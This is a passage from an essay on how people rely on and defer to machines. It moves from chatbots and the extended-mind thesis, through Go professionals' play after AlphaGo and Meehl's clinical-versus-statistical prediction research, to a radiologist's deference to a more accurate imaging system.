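A chatbot most clearly fails the condition of past acceptance. The address in Otto's notebook is there because he once accepted it, whereas most of what a chatbot will tell its user is new to her. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this condition, so someone who argues that a chatbot can be part of its user's mind might drop it. But without it, a person who consults a chatbot about everything and trusts every answer would already believe whatever it is going to tell her about the population of every town in Peru, before she thought to ask. It makes more sense to say that she acquires those beliefs by asking. A chatbot that searched only notes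 she had written or approved would meet the condition, but it would really be a notebook like Otto's that is easier to search.

An ordinary chatbot is therefore a poor candidate for a store of its user's beliefs. It could still be part of her thinking, because the four conditions concern belief and the Tetris button never had to meet them. When she tests an argument in conversation with a chatbot, the exchange may do work she would otherwise do in her head. That is harder to say when she types one line and receives a finished proof, because she does very little of whatever thinking the exchange involves.

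### When the system acts first

Otto also decides when to open his notebook. Smart and colleagues ask whether Digital Andy is itself a system with an extended memory. They conclude that it is not, mainly because a separate app retrieves the passages and supplies them to the language model without any request from the model, though they do not all agree on how much this matters. A person who asks a chatbot a question is in Otto's position, since she starts the search.

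When the technology acts without being asked, she is no longer in his position. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) considers homes and classrooms in which connected devices learn about people and work in the background. It finds that the classical conditions describe such technology poorly. An assistant that selects which messages she sees first each morning influences her before she can consult it or accept anything.

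In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) propose co-regulation as a response to this kind of influence. They want designers to treat a person and an AI system as one thinking unit in which each keeps the other in check. The person sets the goals and makes the value judgements, while the system finds patterns and combines information quickly. They think the danger comes from handing over tasks without deciding who is responsible for judging the results. A search engine shows several sources for the user to compare, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer. The user may feel that she understands the subject even though she has lost the means to check the answer, much as Thamus feared. They recommend systems that give reasons, admit uncertainty, draw on varied sources and prompt users to verify answers when the stakes are high.

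One objection is that people and AI systems are too different to regulate each other, since real coordination needs shared goals and partners who adapt at a similar pace. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that people often coordinate well even when they contribute unequally. That is true, but users and AI companies are unequal in a different way, because a user can correct an answer or change a setting, while the company can change the model for everyone at once.

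The recommendations are sensible, but they fit oddly with the idea that AI is part of the self. People ask for reasons and compare sources when they deal with a witness, but they seldom treat their own memory that way. Someone who thinks a chatbot is entirely outside the mind could accept all the safeguards. Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its central ideas are hard to measure.

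### A mind with a landlord

Clark and Chalmers noticed that if the mind extends into the world, interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* uses Otto's case to consider what their thesis implies for a right to mental integrity. On this view, tearing pages out of Otto's notebook would be closer to injuring him than to damaging his property.

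Hardly anyone would have a reason to tamper with Otto's notebook, but companies routinely alter their chatbots. They update models, change how they handle particular subjects, retire old versions and close accounts, often under terms that the user has accepted. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe an address that someone else had slipped into his notebook. A chatbot's user may not notice a change, because she has no old entry to compare with the new answer. If the chatbot is part of her mind, the company has altered her mind without giving her a reason, rather than just altering a product she trusted.

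The thesis doesn't determine what a company would owe her. It could support a legal right to notice before a model changes, or to continued access to the old one. It could also give her a reason to keep the chatbot outside her mind by continuing to check what it tells her. Otto can copy his notebook into a new one before the old one falls apart. She may be able to download her conversations, but she can keep the model that produced the answers only if it is an open one that she can run on her own computer.

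## Go players after AlphaGo

Go programs now beat every human on even terms, and professionals study with them daily. During a match, however, players may not use any aid and must rely on what they remember and understand. Move-by-move records of professional games also go back decades before programs overtook humans. Go is therefore one of the few activities in which researchers can measure how people's own ability changed after a machine surpassed it.

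### Five games in Seoul

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical turn offers about 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so no computer can work through all the continuations. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* describes another difficulty, judging a position. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the remaining pieces. In Go every stone has the same value, and the lead depends on which groups will survive and connect. Strong players judged this largely by intuition, while programs could hardly determine whether they were winning. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had devised an important search method for Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another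 ten years to beat a professional without a head start.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, needed about a year and a half. One of its neural networks learned to guess where a person would move from 30 million positions in strong players' games. A second learned to estimate who would win from games the program played against itself, an ability earlier programs had lacked. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles. Lee lost 4–1, though he recalls in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory.

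AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game and Lee's 78th move in the fourth, the only game he won, both became famous. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that AlphaGo's move was so unconventional that professional commentators took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. AlphaGo estimated that one human player in ten thousand would have thought of either move. People who said that Go needed intuition were right that calculation alone would not be enough, but they wrongly assumed that only a human could learn to sense who was ahead.

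### Lee Sedol's two complaints

Lee retired in 2019. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* reports that he believed AI was unbeatable and that he would always be second-best. He told the New York Times in 2024 that losing meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing".

Lee gave a different reason to Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review, whose text also appears in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. He said he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". He used to inspire fans by advancing the techniques of the game, and his reason for playing had vanished. His complaint about being second-best concerns rank and is close to what Anders called Promethean shame, but someone who felt no shame could still make the complaint about art.

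Players who stayed in the game have rebuilt their training around Go engines. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens the free program KataGo every morning. It marks its preferred move with a blue spot, and he tries to work out why. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, had to abandon much of what her father, also a professional, had taught her. The engine gives her winning probabilities but no explanations, so she tries to develop a feel for good moves instead of reasoning through each one. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says that even the best players have not worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves. A player who memorises a move she can't explain is deferring to the engine. Lee told business leaders in July 2026 that commentators now explain games by asking AI, according to *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo* (Jo, 2026).

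Lee now sounds less bitter. When he and Hassabis met again in Seoul on 29 April 2026, he said that watching AlphaGo had made him feel that Go players had been "frogs in a well", a Korean idiom for people with a narrow view of the world. The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026) adds that he urged people not to lose control of AI. He also called the match an incredible stroke of luck, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026). In March he had said that human moves carry a player's personality and emotions, and that "the human game can continue", according to The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*. Google hosted the April event and an AI start-up hosted the March one, so he may have been reluctant to air a grievance at either. But he was also hopeful when he spoke to Michelle Kim, and wondered whether AI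 might help people play the flawless, evenly matched game that every professional dreams of.

Go engines are still much stronger than top human players. Lee says in Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he has lost to an engine even with a two-stone head start. Lantz's *go lives* reports that Shin Jin-seo took the same head start, worth roughly one extra move, in 2026 and beat KataGo two games to one after losing the first. The headline of PC Gamer's article, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the head start.

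### Rating 5.8 million moves

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people now play better by using KataGo to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after its own best move and after the human's move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 54 per cent chance of winning and the human's gave 51 per cent, the human's move scored 97. The ratings cover only the first 60 moves of each game.

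The quality of play barely changed for 66 years. It began to rise after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and programs of similar strength became available to players in 2017.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. They compared each game with all earlier ones in the database and found the first move that made its sequence new. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scored 50. Scores rose sharply after AlphaGo, even though they should tend to fall over time as each game adds to the sequences that no longer count as new.

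The paper's title suggests that AI improved play *by* increasing novelty, which is harder to show. Before AlphaGo, the novel move in each game scored about 0.61 points below the other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the other moves improved by about 0.60 points and the novel ones by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. But only one move per game is counted as novel, out of as many as 60. The extra improvement in those moves adds only about a hundredth of a point to the average, so it can't directly explain most of the rise. Novel moves might still have led to better play later in the same games. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

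Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had just memorised the engine's moves. When they left out the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed an improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also did better immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, as if engines had played them before AlphaGo's victory. The novelty of human moves still rose, so the players were not simply repeating sequences from those games.

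These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, though a player may have memorised an engine's second choice, or the first choice of an engine other than KataGo. The results also fit Kim Chae-young's description of her training. She may recognise a good move in a position she has never seen, even if she can't state the principle behind it, much as an apprentice can learn a craft from a master who explains nothing.

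Proving that AI caused the improvement is harder. Strong engines reached the whole profession at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of professionals who went without them. The case depends mainly on timing. After 66 flat years, the improvement began suddenly, just when the engines arrived. That is strong circumstantial evidence, and it is hard to think of another event in those two years that would have had the same effect.

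The measure is also open to question, because an engine rates the moves and players who learn to choose as it does will score better. Its ratings are an excellent guide to winning, but they assume very strong play from then on. A messy move that would confuse a human opponent may get a poor rating and still win the game.

### Who gained most

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used the engine Leela Zero to rate the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. DeepMind had never released AlphaGo to players, so the researchers date the start of the AI era in Go to February 2017, when players first got a superhuman program of their own. Before then, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards the loss shrank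 by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30 per cent.

Players also played the engine's top move more often, as expected if they were learning from it. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after a much weaker program, Crazy Stone, came out in 2015, so having a computer to practise against was not enough. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted less interest. These findings strengthen the case that engines caused the improvement, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean control group and no record of how much any individual used an engine.

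Professionals under 27 gained the most. Their moves improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than those of older players, and their share of wins against older opponents rose from 53.1 to 58.5 per cent. The gap in improvement was greatest in the first 30 moves, and fell from 0.20 to 0.05 points when the researchers averaged over the first 180. They suggest that the opening offers the most to learn because many moves are possible and their consequences are uncertain. It may also matter that openings recur from game to game, so players can reuse what they have studied.

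Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the best. The loss per move fell by up to 49 per cent in the lowest-ranked groups and by up to 45 per cent among the top tenth. Lee, however, said in July 2026 that he had expected engines to level the field, but it had become almost impossible for lower-ranked players to beat the top ones, who used and understood AI better. Both claims can be true because Choi and colleagues measured only the opening, and only up to 2019. If everyone now opens well, weaker players can no longer hope for an early lead, and stronger players can win in the rest of the game.

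### The same few corners

A second study, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), examined how players open in a corner of the board. Over the centuries, players had worked out hundreds of standard sequences that leave both sides about equally well placed. The researchers counted how often each pattern of the first eight alternating moves in a corner appeared in professional games from 2003 to 2021.

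Before the engines, the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of play. Soon afterwards, the top four made up as much as 37 per cent. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a broader measure of concentration, gives the chance that two patterns picked at random from a year's games are the same, and it rose from about one in 200 to one in 20. The new favourite had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon accounted for 18.7 per cent of play. The engines also rated the new patterns as fairer to both sides than the old ones.

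The best players converged most on the same patterns. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because learning from an AI that doesn't explain its moves takes skill, and because the best players had nobody else to learn from.

This finding is compatible with the rise in novelty because the two studies measured different things. Shin and colleagues compared whole games with earlier games, whereas this study compared corner patterns with one another. If professionals drop the traditional patterns and all adopt the same few new ones, but play them in different corners and in a different order, their games can differ from earlier games and still resemble each other. Spectators notice the resemblance. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who also lost to AlphaGo,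 said in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was tiring and painful.

Engines have also given women better access to training. Serious study used to mean joining circles of top male players, who rarely let women in. Now anyone with a computer can study with an engine stronger than any of those men. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs in 2024 as the only woman taking part. Two careers aren't enough to tell how much of this success is due to engines, and Griffin gives no figures for women as a group. Kim does say that the top men had seemed invincible until she analysed their games with AI and saw how often they went wrong. AI made her rivals less intimidating to her, whereas Anders expected machines to make people feel small.

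### Unnecessary obstacles

Professionals play better than before, and all of them still lose to a program that anyone can download. The philosopher Bernard Suits offers a reason why this need not spoil the game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole. It would be easiest to carry it there by hand, but the rules require her to hit it with a club from hundreds of yards away. She accepts this inefficient method because without it there would be no golf.

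Go fits the definition well. A player could surround more territory by moving stones while her opponent looked away, or by asking KataGo where to play. The rules ban all such shortcuts, however strong the engine. Motorcycles have been faster than runners for over a century without making the marathon pointless. The obstacle in Go is another person who is also playing unaided, and that person is now harder to beat because they train with an engine too.

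Lee's complaint about copying from an answer key is a hard case for this account. A player who memorises 20 engine moves at home and plays them the next day breaks no rule, so by Suits's definition she is still playing Go. But for those 20 moves she is remembering good moves instead of finding them, like someone solving a crossword after reading the solution the night before. Suits's definition doesn't show that she is still practising the art Lee learned.

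How much this matters depends on how far into a game the memorised moves extend. Professionals had always learned standard openings by heart, and once a game leaves the known sequences they have to judge for themselves. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages. Players therefore have plenty of room to find their own moves in the middle game, though calculation matters more there than the bold opening ideas Lee was known for.

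Lee's other loss is harder to remedy. People invented the old openings, and he wanted to add new ones to the history of Go, beyond winning games. A machine can prevent that by finding them first, just as a climber can still reach a summit after someone else has, but can no longer be the first.

Suits saw this difficulty. His book imagines a utopia in which machines supply everything people need and all the answers are already known. People who long to build houses or discover truths could still do so as a game, just as a crossword solver chooses not to look at the solution. Yet at the end the book's hero, the Grasshopper, fears that most people would find such a life worthless unless they believed they were doing something useful. Lee seems to have felt this way about Go. Shin Jin-seo doesn't, and says he can play "a kind of Go that tells a story that only a human can". Spectators seem to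 agree. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says games between engines are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting.

### When human and engine played together

Chess players tried lifting the ban. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to the computer Deep Blue the year before, played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult an engine. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Teams of humans and engines beat the strongest engines playing alone, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that when both players have a machine, a weak player could beat a strong one by having a better way of working with it.

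Many people took this as a model for work in general, but the advantage did not last. Humans had been useful because engines had known weaknesses, such as misjudging long-term plans, and someone had to decide which engine to believe when they disagreed. As the engines improved, people were rarely needed for either. By the late 2010s, even grandmasters seldom improved an engine's play by overruling it. Correspondence chess still allows engines, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether the humans add anything.

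The amateurs did win, but at a time when people and machines could still correct each other's mistakes. How long such a period lasts in another field, such as reading medical scans, depends on what knowledge people in that field have that the machine lacks.

### When the result matters to others

Go players had a strong reason to use the engine's advice to build their own skill, because they would have to play without it. Someone who is allowed to use the program all day at work has no such reason. The improvement in Go shows that people can learn a great deal from a machine that outperforms them and gives no explanations, but not that they will when the machine is allowed to do the task for them.

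Suits's defence also doesn't extend beyond games. If a machine can calculate the load on a bridge better than an engineer can, and she still does it by hand because she enjoys the difficulty, she is setting herself an unnecessary obstacle that puts drivers at risk without their agreement. For her work to keep its point, she needs another reason that the people who depend on the result could accept. Go players don't need one, because their opponents have chosen the same obstacles and nobody needs the territory they win.

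Success in Go is also unusually easy to measure, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and players can test the engine's advice over thousands of games. Choi and colleagues warn that fields such as healthcare and finance call for broader and less structured skills. People in those fields may disagree about what a good result is, and may not learn for years whether the advice was sound. Convergence is also more dangerous there. A flawed opening adopted by every Go professional would do little harm beyond making games duller, but banks that all relied on the same flawed forecast could fail in the same week, and their customers could lose their savings.

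## Statistical formulas against clinicians

Unlike Go players, parole boards cannot fully check their own judgement, because they never learn how the prisoners they didn't release would have behaved. Researchers have compared such judgements with formulas since the 1920s, which makes this the longest record of comparisons between human and machine judgement. For much of that time, the formulas were simple enough for a clerk to work out on paper.

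### Same facts, two ways of combining them

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out how to compare clinicians with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished the facts people collect about a case from the way they combine those facts into a prediction. A dental school, for example, might have an applicant's grades, test scores and a rating from an interviewer. A committee can discuss these and form an impression, which is the clinical method, or a clerk can put them into an equation or a table, which is the statistical method. Researchers can apply both methods to the same facts about the same applicants and count which is right more often. Because the facts can include an interviewer's rating, a formula can use human perception as well as test scores.

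*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

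In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had these and also personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the equation did, and men's less well. Another early formula combined psychiatrists' own ratings of patients, including some highly speculative ones, to predict the results of electroshock treatment. It correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, whereas the psychiatrists' overall forecasts identified 52 per cent.

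Meehl found about 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with clinicians' judgment. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. One study had appeared to favor the clinicians, but a later correction showed a tie.

### Sixty-four wins and sixty-four draws

In 1996 Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted one method as better only if its lead was comparable to being right in 60 per cent of cases rather than 50. Formulas were better in 64 studies, experts were better in 8, and the other 64 showed no lead that large. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

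In nearly half the studies, the experts predicted about as well as the formula, which people who quote this result often forget. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl also mention a computerised reading of a personality test that cost about $30, more than the cost of most clinicians' time for the same job.

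In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. Experience and years of training made little difference to how well they did against it. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which experts reliably won, but the eight studies in which they did win had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those wins to chance and the experts' extra information. Experts who won because of extra information would still have a practical advantage over the formula.

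### A copy that beats the original

Formulas outperform clinicians partly because they treat the same facts the same way every time. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, isolated this effect by comparing psychologists with formulas fitted to their own judgments. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings to estimate how much weight that person gave each score. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so each equation reflected only how that psychologist used the scores.

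In 25 of the 29 cases, the equation predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for the typical equation. The gain is small, but it is surprising that an imitation did better at all.

Goldberg's explanation is that a psychologist "has his days". He gets bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same scores differently on Monday and Friday. These random variations can only make him less accurate, and the equation removes them. However, it also removes any real skill he has in noticing patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg sets the two effects against each other:

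Model's advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G measures how closely those two sums agree. C measures how closely the psychologist's departures from his own sum match the best sum's errors, as they would if he were good at spotting patterns. For the typical psychologist, the first term is about 0.072 and the second about 0.046. The psychologists had some skill with patterns, but it improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

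Pooling people's judgements also makes them more consistent. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, the correlation rose to 0.35, and an equation fitted to the averages did no better. Few hospitals, however, could have 29 psychologists rate every patient. A formula from earlier research, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists.

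### Why crude formulas are good enough

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compared a crude formula with the judgment of the committee that admitted graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings of admitted students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave them. Dawes's formula put test scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college on a common scale and gave them equal weight. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use.

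Dawes and his colleague Corrigan even tried formulas with random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction. Across several prediction tasks, these formulas did about as well on average as equations fitted to the judges. Exact weights matter little because different weighted sums usually rank people in much the same order. For example, if two measures are unrelated and on the same scale, a total that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second double.

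The experts contributed by knowing which facts mattered and whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. Dawes cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival, which shows that they had noticed the right features but combined them badly.

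Dawes concluded that a formula should combine the facts but that people were needed to choose and record them. The case for that division of labour is weaker now that AI systems can read images and case notes directly.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting an expert overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and a researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Keeping the prediction would be absurd, but the formula doesn't take broken legs into account. Each such fact is rare, but there are many kinds, so together they may affect quite a few cases.

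An invented example shows when overruling the formula improves accuracy. In it, 5 per cent of cases are special in this way. The formula is right in 92 per cent of ordinary cases but only 50 per cent of special ones. An expert who recognises the special cases gets 99 per cent of them right. If she also decides a quarter of the ordinary cases herself, picked without skill, she gets 80 per cent of those right. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

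| Policy | Ordinary cases right (of 9,500) | Special cases right (of 500) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always follow the formula | 8,740 | 250 | 89.9% |
| Overrule it only in special cases | 8,740 | 495 | 92.35% |
| Also overrule it in a quarter of ordinary cases | 8,455 | 495 | 89.5% |

Her knowledge of the special cases saves 245 predictions, but her unnecessary interventions lose 285, so she would do better never to overrule the formula. With these figures, overruling it in just over a fifth of the ordinary cases would cancel everything she gained.

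Grove and Meehl use similar reasoning against clinicians who cite the broken leg to defend their overrides. If a prediction is a simple yes or no, the expert and the formula can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they seldom are. The argument is slightly too strong, because when a study finds the two about equally accurate, the experts must have been right in about half the disagreements. It also treats all disagreements alike. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that a few well-founded overrides may be hidden among many disagreements caused by inconsistency, and that they know of no study separating the two.

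They recommend a high threshold for overruling a formula. A hip cast meets it, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that it keeps people at home. A parole officer's sense that a prisoner has changed falls short, because the officer may have misread the prisoner, and even a real change of heart may not prevent another offence.

### After seeing a formula fail

Many professionals still used their own judgement. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, then dropped it because it made obvious errors, though neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who could beat it. When a dean was told that a formula's correlation with later success was 0.4 and the admissions committee's was 0.2, the dean replied that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes thought the dean assumed that somebody must be able to predict what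 the formula could not, although much of a young person's career depends on chance.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do. They chose to rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, who in some experiments was the participant. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They also lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

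*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people followed advice more closely when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people, on tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. This is compatible with the finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them fail, because these participants had not watched the algorithm fail. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

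In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small adjustments may sacrifice little accuracy, since they can change a forecast only slightly.

Research on newer AI systems suggests that people's reactions depend on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a human.

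Language models also explain their answers, which the older formulas did not. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read these explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but readers may still mistake a long explanation for a reliable one. Unlike the Ann Arbor clinicians, who gave up on a good formula because they could see its errors, a chatbot's user may keep trusting a wrong answer because it reads well.

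### Is a person owed more than a formula?

Grove and Meehl reject the objection that statistics describe groups, whereas a patient or prisoner is an individual. They give the example of someone considering a dangerous operation who asks how often it works and how many patients die. If the doctor said that percentages were irrelevant because every patient is unique, the patient would be right to be annoyed. A doctor who relies on experience also generalises from earlier patients, usually with poorer records.

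They concede that it can be hard to decide which group a person belongs to. Meehl, for example, was 75 and had a damaged heart valve, but he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking. Each of these facts puts him in a group with a different death rate, and no rule determines exactly which group to use. But an expert who relies on intuition has to make the same choice, and may not notice doing so.

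The reply is less complete when a person wants more than an accurate forecast. A prisoner seeking parole may want to correct a mistake in his file and hear reasons from someone who must answer for the decision. These requests are reasonable even if a hearing doesn't improve the forecast. A parole board can use a formula and still give him a hearing, which may also reveal a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

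Formulas can also reproduce past injustice. Burgess's count included previous offences. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have longer records for the same behaviour. The consistency that makes a formula's predictions more accurate also means that it will count those longer records against them every time.

Defenders reply that experts rely on the same records and that a formula is easier to inspect and correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The algorithm helped American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Predicting measures of illness instead of costs greatly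 reduced the disparity. The same fault would have been harder to find in thousands of doctors' private impressions, and harder still to correct. But this defence works only if someone outside the company that made the formula can examine it and its results.

The hospital algorithm also predicted the wrong thing, cost instead of need. Dawes heard a similar objection about student grades and teachers' ratings, which are weak predictors of what someone will achieve over a career. He replied that nobody had given a reason to think experts would be better at predicting the distant future when they were worse at predicting the near future. Critics had had 25 years to produce an example. That is a good answer to the claim that experts would win on a better test, but it doesn't show that grades are the right thing to predict.

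Dawes describes a way of keeping these questions apart. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and supporters and opponents brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policy-makers what mattered to them. They named stopping an attacker, limiting injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these points but, as in Protagoras's Athens, advised only on their craft and did not decide what the policy should aim for. The policy-makers could not agree on how much each point mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

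### How confident can an expert be?

Grove and Meehl reject the objection from some clinicians that the studies don't apply to them. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician who has never tracked his own accuracy has no reason to assume he is one of them. In Goldberg's study, 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than an equal-weight formula, and none did better than the best-fitting one.

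Experience often fails to correct this confidence. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers will tip badly, neglects them and gets bad tips, which seems to prove him right. An admissions committee sees some of its choices succeed, perhaps because the course was good, and never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done.

Even accurate feedback can mislead. In the broken-leg example, the expert who overrules the formula too often is right in 83 per cent of the cases she takes over. She may well conclude that her interventions help, unless she also checks the formula's answers for those cases and finds that it would have been right in 85 per cent of them.

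A clinician can test a formula against her own judgment by writing down both predictions before she knows the outcome. Grove and Meehl suggest that a trainee or a supervised clerk could keep the record, and that a few hundred cases would show how well the formula works in a particular clinic. The record would also show whether her predictions improve when she overrides the formula. Until she has one, the evidence gives her more reason to trust her observations of a patient than the overall prediction she makes from them.

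## Medical images and how far to defer

Suppose a radiologist has compared her own readings with a computer system's over several hundred scans and found that the system is right more often. She sees a small shadow on a chest X-ray and takes it for a tumour, but the system has classed the image as clear. She knows from her records that the system is more likely to be right, but it is less clear what she should do with her own opinion once she has decided to defer to the system.

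Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of epistemic authority. An epistemic authority is a source markedly more likely than oneself to be right about some subject. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. In the example used here, the radiologist is right about 80 per cent of scans and the system about 90 per cent, so the system makes about half as many mistakes.

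### Setting one's own reasons aside

On the pre-emption view, an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on the matter. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea for practical authority, which concerns what people should do. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry or the cost of a ticket.

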